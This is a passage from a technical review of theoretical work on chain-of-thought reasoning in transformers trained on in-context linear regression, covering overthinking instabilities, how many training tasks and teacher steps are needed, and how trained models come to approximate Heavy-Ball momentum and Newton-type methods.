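*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a one-layer model on the weight prediction task itself, without a teacher. Jianhao Huang, the first author of the earlier paper, is a co-author. The model runs for k forward passes, and the loss compares only the last output with w*. The paper assumes infinitely many examples in each prompt, so that S equals the true covariance.

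In training, the inputs have variance γ_1 in every direction in half of the prompts and γ_2 in the other half. The test prompts use another variance, γ_Q, between 0 and γ_1 + γ_2. Let a be the average of γ_1 and γ_2, and b half the distance between them. Theorem 3.3 then states that for every even k, the best weights have zero training loss. Their loss on the test prompts is

d · [((a − γ_Q)^k − b^k) / (a^k − b^k)]²,

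which falls steadily as k increases.

The weights behind this formula show how a model can be right in training without having learned a general method. In every direction, the eigenvalues of the two trainable blocks are

u = 1 − (b/a)^k and v = −1/(a·u).

With u = 1, this would be gradient descent with step size 1/a, and after k steps it would leave a fraction (b/a)^k of the error for both training variances. Here k must be even because the error for the larger variance changes sign at every step. With u slightly below 1, the estimates converge to w*/u, which is beyond w*. After exactly k steps they have covered a fraction u of the way there, so they equal w*.

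For example, let the training variances be 1 and 3, so that a = 2 and b = 1. The loss for the test prompts, as a share of the loss from always answering zero, is then:

| Forward passes k | u | Step size −v | Loss at variance 2 | Loss at variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 11% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.533 | 0.44% | 7.3% |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.502 | 0.0015% | 0.93% |
| 16 | 0.99998 | 0.500 | below 0.0001% | 0.01% |

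With k = 2, the estimates converge to 1.33w*, and the answer is correct only because the model stops after two passes. At variance 1, two more passes would move the estimate from w* to 1.25w*. With k = 16, the estimates converge to almost exactly w*, and the weights are very close to those of ordinary gradient descent. The training loss is zero in every row, so it can't be used to detect this difference.

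This answers part of the sceptic's objection. The loss has no term for gradient descent, yet the best weights approach it as k grows, because the same weights have to work for k successive steps. However, Xue and colleagues allow only two blocks of the matrices to vary and require them to share their eigenvectors, so every candidate already resembles a gradient step. The theorem also describes the weights with the lowest loss, but doesn't prove that training reaches them. It is therefore still unproved that a model can learn the full procedure from random weights and final answers alone.

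### Why more iteration can favour general solutions

A second example in the same paper shows the effect of repetition more clearly, because the model can repeat any function. The task is to move from each of seven points on a circle to the next, and training covers six of the points. A function that the model applies only once can match these six and send the seventh anywhere.

Now suppose that the answer must come from applying one function eight times. By then, every starting point has reached a closed loop. Only two answers then fit the six training points: the full circle, and a loop of six points that skips one. No function produces the six-point loop when applied eight times, because 8 and 6 have a common factor, so only the full circle, the correct answer, remains. More repetitions don't always rule out more answers, though. With 11 repetitions, both answers are possible again, because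 11 and 6 have no common factor.

Repetition cannot always rule out such shortcuts, and Xue and colleagues analyse a case in which one persists. The model has to multiply a number by 2, but one part of it can multiply by at most 1.1 per step, while another part can memorise the training answers. Memorising lets the model fit the training data from the beginning, and its training loss stays below 0.006 for any number of steps. Its loss on new inputs is at least 0.81 with one step and at most 0.056 with eight or more, since eight steps can multiply the number by up to 1.1⁸, or about 2.14. The improvement depends on regularization, a penalty on large weights that is greater for memorising than for multiplying.

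### Longer training on other tasks

Xue and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two kinds of trained model. The first was a looped transformer with a single repeated layer. Its input was a sequence of 12 symbols from an alphabet of four. Starting at the last symbol, the model had to jump to the position right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the same symbol. After four such jumps, it had to output the symbol it reached. They trained it only on sequences in which the visited positions added up to an even number.

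About 2 loops were enough to bring accuracy close to 100% on new sequences from the training distribution, although the task involves four successive jumps. On sequences with an odd sum, accuracy kept improving up to about 44 loops, averaged over eight training runs. When the researchers gave the model a label for the current loop, accuracy improved up to about 36 loops.

In the second test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to find roots of polynomials, with a reward only for correct answers. They varied the maximum number of tokens the model could generate during training. On new polynomial problems, accuracy peaked at a limit of 256 tokens and then dropped slightly. On mixed arithmetic, a different kind of problem, accuracy rose steadily up to the highest limit of 4,096. The pattern was the same when all the models could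 generate up to 4,096 tokens in the test, so the difference came from training and not from the limit at test time.

Response lengths suggest an explanation. Under limits of 128 and 256 tokens, the reward stayed near zero at first and rose when responses suddenly became shorter, with little intermediate reasoning. Under the 4,096-token limit, responses grew longer throughout training. In one example, the model with the 256-token limit gave the roots of a cubic equation as −4, −2 and ½. Two of these are wrong, but its final answer was correct. The model with the 4,096-token limit tested possible roots, factored the polynomial and found all three roots.

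These results come from three training runs per limit, with 100 test problems of each kind, and they do not identify the algorithm the language model learned. They do show that when only the answer is rewarded, the room for reasoning in training can change the method a model learns, even if accuracy on familiar problems stays about the same. Xue and colleagues do not expect this everywhere. Longer reasoning in training may not help with new kinds of problem if a shortcut survives repetition and regularization does little to discourage it.

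## When do extra reasoning steps help, and when do they make the answer worse?

A model that reads back its own estimates applies the same learned update on every forward pass. In the noiseless regression task, that update has the form w_{t+1} = w_t − AS(w_t − w*), where S = XXᵀ/n comes from the prompt and the matrix A comes from training. Subtracting both sides from w* and repeating the step t times gives

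w* − w_t = (I − AS)^t w*.

In general, each pass multiplies the error by the matrix I − AS. Plain gradient descent is the case A = ηI. The error shrinks to zero if all eigenvalues of this matrix are below 1 in absolute value, and it eventually grows if any is above 1. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* uses AS/α in place of AS because it scales the inputs differently.

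The difference is hardly visible after one pass. Suppose S has the eigenvalue 1.9 in one of ten directions and 0.9 in the other nine, and w* has components of equal size in all ten. With A = I, the error factors are −0.9 and 0.1, so one pass leaves 9% of the squared error and 20 passes leave 0.15%. Now let A be 10% too large in the first direction only, which makes the factor there −1.09. One pass still leaves only 13% of the squared error, but every later pass makes the answer worse. After 20 passes, the squared error is about three times what it was at the start.

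In these models, overthinking is therefore an instability. The loss after a single pass is an average over all directions, but the result of a long run depends on the worst direction. Studies of language models also report overthinking, but they don't give an explicit formula for the update.

### Repeating an update learned for one pass

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, train a one-layer linear attention model to output w* in a single pass. It generates intermediate estimates only at test time, so it never sees a teacher trajectory. The training inputs may have any covariance matrix Λ. From a start in which most blocks already have the right form, gradient descent on the expected loss converges to a global minimum. There, A is the inverse of

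Γ = (1 + 1/n)Λ + (tr(Λ)/n) I,

where n is the number of examples in a training prompt and tr(Λ) is the sum of the eigenvalues of Λ. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, Γ⁻¹ is n/(n + d + 1) times the identity, which is the best single step size that Huang and colleagues derived.

Javanmard and colleagues describe the repeated update as an approximate Newton's method. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Here that matrix is S, and its average over prompts is Λ. Γ is Λ plus a term that keeps the steps small in directions with little variance, where a short prompt gives an unreliable estimate.

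If the test prompts are long and have the same covariance as the training prompts, each pass multiplies the slowest component of the error by about

1/(1 + n/(1 + H)), with H = tr(Λ)/λ_min.

Javanmard and colleagues call H the hardness of the task. It is at least d, and it is large when some direction has much less variance than the rest. Longer training prompts make the factor smaller, but a model trained on short prompts can reach the same accuracy with more passes. With d = 10 and equal variances, H is 10, and bringing the squared error below 1% of its starting value takes 4 passes for a model trained on 10 examples per prompt, 3 for 20 examples and 2 for 30. If the variances are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/10, H is about 29, and a model trained on 20 examples per prompt needs 5 passes instead of 3.

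The extra passes replace examples only in the training prompts. For t passes, the theorem requires at least on the order of t²d examples in the test prompt, so longer chains need longer test prompts.

This trade-off appeared in experiments with d = 10, both in linear attention models given 10, 20 or 30 examples per prompt and in a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer given 20, 30 or 40. These experiments test the theory only loosely. Training and test prompts had the same length, so the experiments can't separate the effect of shorter training prompts from that of shorter test prompts. The GPT-2-style model also generated intermediate estimates during training, while the theory assumes that models do so only at test time.

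### Directions missing from the training data

The learned matrix Γ⁻¹ compensates for the spread of the training inputs, so it can overcorrect when the test inputs have a different spread. In a direction where the test variance is s and Γ has the value γ, one pass multiplies the error by about 1 − s/γ. If γ is less than half of s, this factor is below −1 and the estimates diverge with repeated passes. This can happen in directions that are rare in training, because the model has learned to take large steps there.

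Javanmard and colleagues trained models on inputs whose variances were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, then tested them on inputs with equal variances and the same total. Test error rose with the number of passes in both the linear model and the GPT-2 model. Longer prompts made this worse, although they had helped when the training and test inputs matched.

This follows from the formula for Γ. If the variances add up to 10, the rarest training direction has a variance of 0.34. Its learned multiplier is 1.16 for prompts with 20 examples and 1.46 for 30, and it approaches 2.93 as prompts get longer. With a test variance of 1, the factor is then −0.16 for 20 examples and −0.46 for 30, and it approaches −1.93. The factors for 20 and 30 examples would be stable if every test prompt had exactly average variances. But a prompt with so few examples in ten dimensions contains directions in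 which the inputs vary more than twice as much as average, and there the factor can drop below −1.

To avoid this, Javanmard and colleagues propose choosing the mix of training tasks so that Γ matches the covariance of the target task. The mix should cover every direction the target needs and favour tasks that resemble the target. If the target is hard, at least half of the training prompts must come from tasks that also have some direction with very little variance, because averaging easy tasks cannot produce such a direction. They report that this selection prevented overthinking in simulations.

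They also looked for the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy on greatest common divisors and another on polynomial roots, then tested both on greatest common divisors:

| Model | Accuracy, responses under 1,000 characters | Accuracy, 1,000 to 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Trained on divisors | 75% | 38.4% |
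| Trained on polynomials | 29% | 20.8% |

The model trained on polynomials falls further behind the original when responses are long, which Javanmard and colleagues take as support for their theory. This is weak evidence because the comparison groups problems by the length of each model's own responses, instead of making a model reason for longer on the same problem. The longer responses may be answers to harder problems.

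### Too few training tasks

The analysis so far assumes unlimited training tasks, which makes the learned matrix exactly Γ⁻¹. Under that assumption, overthinking occurs only when the training and test data are mismatched or the test prompts are very short. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan show that training on a limited number of tasks can cause overthinking even when training and test tasks come from the same distribution.

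They train on M tasks with n examples each, again for a single pass, and let d, n and M grow together. Two ratios describe the data: α = n/d, the number of examples per dimension, and τ = M/d, the number of training tasks per dimension. The matrix A has d² entries and each task supplies d equations, so τ must exceed 1 for the tasks to determine A. Even then, one update cannot recover w* exactly from a prompt, so the equations from different tasks are slightly inconsistent. The best fit to all of them leaves a random error in A that shrinks only as τ grows.

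The matrices A and S generally have different eigenvectors, so it isn't possible to follow each direction separately. Takanami and Pehlevan instead expand the power (I − AS)^t. The expected squared error, divided by the error of the zero vector, is

E_t = Σ_p Σ_q C(t,p) C(t,q) (−1)^{p+q} c_pq,

where p and q run from 0 to t, C(t,p) is a binomial coefficient, and c_pq is the average of (1/d) tr[(AS)^p (SAᵀ)^q]. They find all these averages at once as the coefficients of u^p v^q in a single function. Without noise and regularization, it is

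F(u,v) = α g(u) g(v) / {α − (g(u) − 1)(g(v) − 1)[1 + (α + g(u) + g(v) − 1)/(α(τ − 1))]}.

Here g(u) is the average of 1/(1 − uηs) over the eigenvalues s of S, with η = α/(α + 1), which is the best single step size n/(n + d + 1) for large d. The number of tasks appears only in the term with τ − 1, which accounts for the random errors in A. The derivation uses standard methods from random matrix theory that are not fully rigorous, but Takanami and Pehlevan report close agreement with simulations.

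For α = 2, the formula gives the following errors:

| Forward passes | Unlimited tasks | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.340 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.282 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.255 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.239 |
| 7 | 0.034 | 0.235 |
| 8 | 0.027 | 0.240 |

In 100 dimensions, the last column corresponds to 200 training tasks with 200 examples each. With so few tasks, the first pass removes only half as much of the error as it would with unlimited tasks, and the eighth makes the answer worse. The error keeps growing in later passes, at a rate that approaches 24% per pass.

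### The critical number of tasks

Whether long chains converge depends on a critical value of τ. With noiseless training outputs, the general formula simplifies to

τ_c = 1 + (α + 3)/(α(α − 1)) for α > 1, and τ_c = 1 + (3α + 1)/(1 − α) for α < 1.

Some values are:

| Examples per dimension α | Critical tasks per dimension τ_c |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 38 |
| 1.1 | 38 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
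| 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 |

Takanami and Pehlevan distinguish four regimes. If τ is below τ_c, long chains lead to overthinking. If τ is above τ_c and α is above 1, the error falls exponentially to zero. If τ equals τ_c and α is above 1, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. If τ is above τ_c but α is below 1, the estimates converge to a wrong answer and the error levels off.

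The critical value is highest near α = 1 because the learned step is almost too large there even without errors in A. At α = 1, the average step size η is ½, and the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the largest eigenvalue of S at 4. The error factor in that direction is 1 − ½·4 = −1, so even a perfect A is on the edge of divergence. With unlimited tasks, the largest error factor in absolute value is 0.94 at α = 2, 0.8 at α = 4 and 0.57 at α = 10, so A can have larger errors before the iteration diverges. This fits the earlier finding that von Oswald and colleagues' attention layer diverged when they applied it repeatedly, since their prompts had ten examples in ten dimensions (α = 1).

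A little noise in the training outputs makes the model learn a slightly smaller step, which adds stability. If the noise has 1% of the variance of the outputs, the critical value at α = 1 is about 12.6 instead of infinite.

Once there are enough tasks, the number of examples determines the speed. With unlimited tasks and α above 1, the squared error eventually shrinks per pass by a factor of about

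4α/(α + 1)²,

which is 0.89 at α = 2 and 0.64 at α = 4. More examples therefore make every pass more effective.

If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the prompt contains no information about some components of w*, and no number of passes can recover them. The error then settles at

(1 − α)(τ − 1)/(τ − 2).

With α = 0.5 and τ = 10, this is 0.56. At least 0.5 is unavoidable because half the directions have no data. The rest comes from the errors in A, which shift the estimate in those directions.

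Adding examples can turn a stable chain into an unstable one. With τ = 10, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the error after one pass from 0.74 to 0.58. But it also raises the critical value from 6 to 38, which is above τ, so only the longer prompt leads to overthinking. At α = 2, the chain is stable again and its error goes to zero.

### The best number of steps

In the overthinking regime, the model should stop after an optimal number of passes t*, which was 7 in the example with α = 2 and τ = 2. As τ approaches τ_c from below, t* grows in proportion to 1/(τ_c − τ), and the error at t* falls in proportion to 1/√t*. Halving the distance to τ_c therefore doubles the useful length of the chain but lowers the best error by only about 29%. Just above τ_c, the model doesn't need to stop, and for α above 1 the error can become arbitrarily small.

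The best stopping point therefore depends on the training data as well as the prompt, so a limit on reasoning length that suits one model may be too long for another with the same architecture. However, these results are averages over many prompts, and they do not show how to tell from a single chain whether it has passed its best estimate.

### How much teacher supervision is enough?

Both papers so far train the model for a single pass. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, by the same Takanami and Pehlevan, trains it on teacher trajectories of K gradient descent steps and lets it continue for longer at test time. The learned update is

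w_{t+1} = w_t − (η/n)X(XᵀBw_t − y).

The trainable matrix B multiplies the current estimate before the model compares its predictions with the outputs. When B = I, the update is exactly gradient descent. The paper uses A = −ηB instead of B. The other parameters that matter stay fixed at suitable values.

The required amount of training data follows from counting equations. The first teacher step starts from w_0 = 0, where B has no effect, so it contains no information about B. Each task therefore provides K − 1 useful steps. If α is above 1, each useful step supplies d equations, and B has d² unknown entries. Training determines B if M(K − 1)d is larger than d², which means that the budget

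φ = τ(K − 1)

must exceed 1. In 100 dimensions, this takes more than 100 tasks with two-step trajectories, but only more than 10 tasks with eleven-step trajectories.

If each prompt has fewer examples than there are dimensions (n < d), a teacher step shows the effect of B only in the directions of those examples, so it supplies n equations instead of d. The condition then becomes φ > 1/α. With 50 examples per prompt in 100 dimensions, the number of tasks required doubles in both cases, to more than 200 in one and more than 20 in the other. The general condition is φ > max(1, 1/α).

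Above this threshold, the model reproduces gradient descent at any depth, even far beyond the K steps in its training data. The threshold is sharper than in the single-pass setting. With α = 2, single-pass training needs 3.5 tasks per dimension to be stable, and some error in A always remains. Two-step trajectories need only one task per dimension to determine B exactly. The model can reproduce every teacher step without error, so the equations are consistent even if the outputs contain noise. However, the two settings train different parts of the model, so comparing these numbers does not isolate the benefit of trajectories.

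The count treats all teacher steps as equally informative. This is correct in the theory because the iterates of one trajectory are linearly independent. In practice, successive iterates become almost identical as gradient descent converges, so late steps may add little. Takanami and Pehlevan therefore suggest that shorter trajectories from more varied tasks may be better when successive states are redundant.

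### Accumulated and amplified errors

Below the threshold, the error can grow in two ways, which a one-dimensional example illustrates. Let S = 1, w* = 1 and η = 0.4, so that the update is w_{t+1} = w_t − 0.4(Bw_t − 1). The estimates for three values of B are:

| Forward passes | B = 1 | B = 0 | B = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.46 |
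| 5 | 0.92 | 2.0 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 74.7 |

All three models give the same answer after one pass, because they start from zero. With B = 0, each pass adds the same amount regardless of the current estimate. The estimate passes the right answer and keeps going, so its squared error grows in proportion to t², which Takanami and Pehlevan call error accumulation. With B = −0.5, each pass multiplies the existing estimate by 1.2 before adding to it, and the error grows exponentially, which they call error amplification.

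If α is above 1 and φ is below 1, only accumulation occurs. The learned B equals the identity on the directions spanned by the teacher's iterates and zero on all others. The model performs gradient descent on the part of the problem that training covered and overshoots steadily on the rest.

With short prompts, the result depends on the amount of supervision in a less obvious way. In one of their examples, there are 96 dimensions, 60 examples per prompt and two-step trajectories. The theory for large d then predicts:

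| Training tasks | Behaviour of long chains |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 55 | Quadratic growth of the error |
| 55 to 65 | Exponential growth |
| 66 to 153 | Bounded error |
| 154 or more | Gradient descent |

Going from 40 tasks to 60 therefore makes long chains much worse. With very little supervision, the model makes little use of its estimate, so error accumulates slowly. With somewhat more, it begins to use the estimate, but short prompts don't yet determine how, and using it wrongly feeds errors back into the next step. At 66 tasks the model still hasn't learned gradient descent, but from there on the error stops growing, because every remaining direction either has a stable factor or receives no input from the prompt.

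Simulations at this size went through the same phases in the same order. The derivation for short prompts uses more approximations than the one for long prompts, including an assumption about where the eigenvalues change sign. The exact boundaries between phases are therefore less certain than the condition for recovering gradient descent.

Takanami and Pehlevan point to a similar pattern in language models, whose performance can drop and then recover during fine-tuning on long chains of thought. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because that pattern appears as a model is trained for longer, while the theory compares fully trained models with different amounts of data.

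### Do the predictions hold with softmax attention?

The exact results depend on linear attention with most parameters fixed. In both papers, Takanami and Pehlevan also trained complete attention layers, with and without softmax, and compared their behaviour with the theory.

*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* reports experiments with models that were trained for a single pass in 50 dimensions and then run repeatedly on 4,096 new tasks. The softmax model showed steady improvement, saturation or overthinking, depending on the data. Overthinking was most common with few training tasks, and adding more extended the range in which extra passes helped. More examples made the error fall faster, but long chains could also do worse with more examples than with fewer, as the theory predicts near α = 1.

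The softmax model did not improve at the predicted speed. Its error fell more gradually than that of the fully trained linear model, which fell almost exponentially. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that this may be because the softmax weights always sum to one, which limits how far a single pass can move the estimate. The experiments therefore support the broad pattern of regimes for softmax attention, but not the formulas for τ_c or the rate of decay.

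In the experiments with teacher trajectories, the models were trained on two-step trajectories and run for 128 passes at test time, using 32 dimensions and 24 examples per prompt. With enough training tasks, both the linear model and a two-head softmax model remained stable far beyond the two steps they were trained on. As predicted, intermediate amounts of supervision hurt both models. The error was fairly low with few tasks, grew rapidly along the chain with somewhat more, and dropped abruptly once there were enough.

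The distinction between accumulation and amplification held only in the linear model, where a fairly sharp change divided the failing cases. In the softmax model the change was gradual. Takanami and Pehlevan's explanation is that a linear layer repeats the same map on every pass, while a softmax layer's effect on small errors depends on the current estimate. One softmax chain can therefore amplify errors at some steps and carry them along at others.

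All these models could also attend only to certain tokens. In the single-pass experiments, the newest estimate could attend to the examples and earlier estimates, but not to itself. In the trajectory experiments, it could attend only to the examples. In the hand-built construction, softmax gives estimate tokens weight that they should not have, and the second restriction removes this problem completely. A standard language model has no such restriction and would have to learn from its training data which earlier tokens to ignore.

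## Can the generated steps run a faster method than gradient descent?

In gradient descent only the newest estimate matters, so a model does best to ignore the older ones, but faster methods use them too. Huang and colleagues ended by asking whether chain of thought could let a transformer do more than repeat the same step. In October 2026, Yuxuan Cai and Yuan Cao gave a partial answer in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*. Their one-layer model first learns gradient descent from a teacher and then, with further training, comes close to a faster method that the teacher did not show it.

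### Momentum

The faster method is Heavy-Ball, also known as Polyak momentum. It takes a gradient step and adds a fraction β of the previous change:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (η/n)X(Xᵀw_t − y) + β(w_t − w_{t−1}).

The first step has no previous change, so it is an ordinary gradient step. In a flat direction, successive changes point the same way, and the extra term speeds up progress. In a steep direction, the estimate overshoots and the changes alternate in sign, so the extra term partly cancels them, which allows a larger step size.

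With the best constant values of η and β, the error eventually shrinks per step by a factor of

(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1),

compared with (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) for gradient descent. *Halting Time is Predictable for Large Models* (2020) derives the same ratio for the average loss on large random problems.

The earlier example with eigenvalues 0.5 and 2 has κ = 4. The best values for Heavy-Ball are η = 8/9 and β = 1/9, and the long-run factor is 1/3 instead of 0.6. The table gives the size of the remaining error in each coordinate:

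| Steps | Gradient descent, both coordinates | Heavy-Ball, first | Heavy-Ball, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Heavy-Ball has a slightly larger error in the second coordinate at first, but it brings both errors below 0.01 in 7 steps, while gradient descent takes 10.

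### Reading the previous estimate

Heavy-Ball computes each new estimate from the previous two, w_t and w_{t−1}. A transformer that overwrites its estimate at every layer loses the older one unless it stores a copy. *Toward generalizable learning of all (linear) first-order methods via memory augmented Transformers* (2024) therefore adds a memory for past gradients, which lets a linear transformer imitate momentum methods. A chain of thought already has this kind of memory because every estimate stays in the sequence, where attention can read it.

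For a Heavy-Ball step, attention has to add β times the newest estimate and subtract β times the one before it. Huang and colleagues' hand-built layer doesn't use that older estimate, but Cai and Cao's model has an extra block that copies earlier estimates into the output.

To do so, the layer must tell the two apart. Each estimate token carries a position label, and in the theoretical model the score of an earlier estimate depends only on its own label and the label of the newest token. Without labels, all estimates would get the same score, and the layer could only add them all up with equal weight.

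### Training without a Heavy-Ball teacher

Stage 1 of the training uses teacher forcing on gradient descent iterates, as in Huang and colleagues' work. In stage 2, the teacher disappears. The model generates T estimates, each from its own earlier outputs, and the loss averages their squared distances from the true vector w*:

(1/2T) Σ_{t=1}^{T} E‖w_t − w*‖².

The target at every step is the true vector, so the loss doesn't require any particular sequence of intermediate estimates. A model that gets closer to the true vector than gradient descent does in the same number of steps has a lower loss.

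Cai and Cao compare stage 1 to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and stage 2 to reinforcement learning after pretraining. They say these comparisons only motivate the set-up and do not support conclusions about how language models are trained in general. Stage 2 also gives the model far more information than reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer would, because it provides the exact error vector of every intermediate estimate.

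### Why the result is Heavy-Ball

Each forward pass of this model can multiply by the matrix S one more time, so after t passes the estimate has the form p(S)w*, where p is a polynomial of degree at most t with no constant term. Gradient descent produces one such polynomial, p(λ) = 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t, where λ is an eigenvalue of S. Stage 2 favours polynomials whose values at the eigenvalues of S are closest to 1 on average.

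Cai and Cao prove that Heavy-Ball, with the best η and β for each step, produces exactly the best polynomial of degree t. No method that multiplies by S once per step can do better on average. Heavy-Ball needs only one previous estimate, even though all the earlier ones are available. *Only Tails Matter* (2022) explains that this is because the best error polynomials are orthogonal to one another in a suitable sense. Any such family obeys a three-term recurrence, which gives each polynomial from the two before it.

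The best coefficients vary from step to step at first. *Average-case Acceleration Through Spectral Density Estimation* (2020) derives them for eigenvalues that follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and shows that they converge to constants. *Universal Average-Case Optimality of Polyak Momentum* (2020) proves that the optimal methods approach ordinary momentum for almost any distribution of eigenvalues.

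The discovery is less mysterious because the architecture restricts the model to polynomials in S, and among these, Heavy-Ball's give the lowest stage 2 loss. It still had to be shown that training finds them, since the loss is not convex and each output affects all later ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.3 states that gradient flow brings the stage 2 loss within any chosen ε of its minimum. For every t from T/2 up to T, the trained model's estimate w_{t+1} is then close to Heavy-Ball's iterate w_t^HB:

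E‖w_{t+1} − w_t^HB‖² ≤ ε · E‖w_t^HB − w*‖².

With ε = 0.01, the typical distance between the two is at most a tenth of Heavy-Ball's own distance from the answer.

The model is one step behind because its weights fix a single step size for the newest estimate, while the best Heavy-Ball method changes its step size over time. The fixed step size restricts the coefficient of the highest power of S. The model can still set the lower coefficients freely by combining earlier estimates, so at step t + 1 it can nearly match the best polynomial of degree t. The unwanted highest term shrinks exponentially.

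The theorem requires n to grow in proportion to d, with d/n at most 0.1. If n grew much faster, S would approach the identity and momentum would have no advantage. The teacher's step size must be between 0.4 and 0.9. Most weight blocks start at zero, and one is held at zero.

The remaining conditions require impractically large n and d when ε is small. Both must be at least of order exp(log⁴(1/ε)). If the unstated constant is 1, each must be at least about 1.6 trillion for ε = 0.1 and 10^195 for ε = 0.01. Cai and Cao point out that ε = 0.5 is enough to establish the faster rate, and the size condition is then mild.

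The number of steps T must be of order (log d)^{1/4}, which grows extremely slowly, but the proof also assumes that (d/n)²T is at least 1,024·(log d)^{1/4}. At d/n = 0.1, T must exceed 100,000, and the guarantee starts only halfway through the chain, when Heavy-Ball's error would be far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The theorem shows which algorithm the training objective leads to in the limit, and the evidence for chains of realistic length comes from experiments.

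### How many steps momentum saves

For d/n = 0.1 and large d, the eigenvalues of S lie between (1 − √0.1)² and (1 + √0.1)², or about 0.47 and 1.73, by the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the condition number is about 3.7. Gradient descent with the best fixed step size multiplies the slowest-shrinking error component by 0.575 per step. Heavy-Ball's factor is √0.1, or about 0.316, with η close to 1 and β close to 0.1. Reducing the error by a factor of 10,000 takes about 17 steps of gradient descent or 8 of Heavy-Ball, and the trained model would need 9 because of its lag.

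These are asymptotic rates, which describe long runs in very large dimensions. They also overstate the difference somewhat, because few eigenvalues lie near the ends of the range. If the squared error is averaged over all directions, gradient descent needs only about 13 steps for the same reduction, while Heavy-Ball still needs 8. A badly chosen step size adds more steps than a lack of momentum does. With η = 0.4, the lowest value the theorem allows for the teacher, the slowest component needs 45 steps.

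Heavy-Ball's advantage grows as the problem becomes harder. At d/n = 0.5, κ is about 34, and the long-run factors are 0.943 for gradient descent and 0.707 for Heavy-Ball. At these rates, the same reduction takes 157 steps of gradient descent and 27 of Heavy-Ball.

### The experiments

Cai and Cao ran their experiments at d/n = 0.5, outside the theorem's range, using 16 dimensions with 32 examples and 12 dimensions with 24 examples. The models started from small random weights, with no block held fixed, and generated up to 24 estimates. The researchers used the Adam optimizer and dropped teacher forcing, even in stage 1. They report similar results when they follow the theoretical set-up strictly.

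After both stages, the model's error closely matched that of a tuned Heavy-Ball method in both settings. After only stage 1, the model performed like gradient descent. So did a model without position labels, even after both stages. This second result fits the explanation that the layer needs labels to identify the previous estimate.

Stage 2 did not work on its own. When training started from random weights, the gradients always eventually became infinite or undefined, and smaller learning rates only delayed the failure. This is probably because each output passes through the model up to 24 times, so the loss contains very high powers of the weights. Training the model to imitate gradient descent first puts it in a region where repeated updates are stable, and stage 2 can then find a better method.

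The learned coefficients are fixed for each position in the chain and are the same for every prompt, so they may work badly on a prompt with unusual eigenvalues. The conjugate gradient method avoids this problem by calculating a new step size and momentum coefficient from the data at every step. *NLAFormer* (2025) proves that one transformer layer with two heads can represent one iteration of conjugate gradient, so looping the layer runs the method. That result is for a looped model with hand-chosen weights, so it does not show that training on a chain of thought would find the method.

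### Newton-type methods

Momentum changes how a method combines gradients. Newton's method instead corrects each gradient with the inverse of S. On least squares, one such step gives the exact answer, but computing the inverse is as hard as solving the problem. The iterative version approaches the inverse through a series of matrices M_k:

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_kSM_k.

The estimate of w* after k steps is M_k Xy/n. Substituting the update into I − M_{k+1}S gives

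I − M_{k+1}S = (I − M_kS)².

Each step therefore squares the error factor. A factor of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles each time. If M_0 = ηI, the error after k steps is (I − ηS)^(2^k) w*, exactly the error that 2^k steps of gradient descent would leave. A thousandfold reduction of the slowest component takes about the following numbers of steps, if Heavy-Ball's first step has the size that is best for gradient descent:

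| Condition number κ | Gradient descent | Heavy-Ball | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 14 | 6 |
| 100 | 346 | 46 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 3,454 | 146 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 | 462 | 16 |

However, each Newton step takes more computation and memory than a step of gradient descent or Heavy-Ball. Newton's method multiplies matrices by each other and has to store one of them between steps, while the other two methods multiply matrices by vectors.

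### Do trained layers use second-order methods?

Methods with this kind of convergence are called second-order methods, because they use the second derivatives of the loss as well as the gradient. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that trained transformers resemble second-order methods more than gradient descent. This challenged the then-common view that each layer performs one gradient step.

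They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with softmax attention on regression problems with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. They then froze the model and trained a separate output map for each layer to measure how good the prediction was at that depth. For each layer, they looked for the number of gradient descent or iterative Newton steps that produced the most similar errors.

From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer corresponded to about 3 more Newton iterations. The corresponding number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some individual layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

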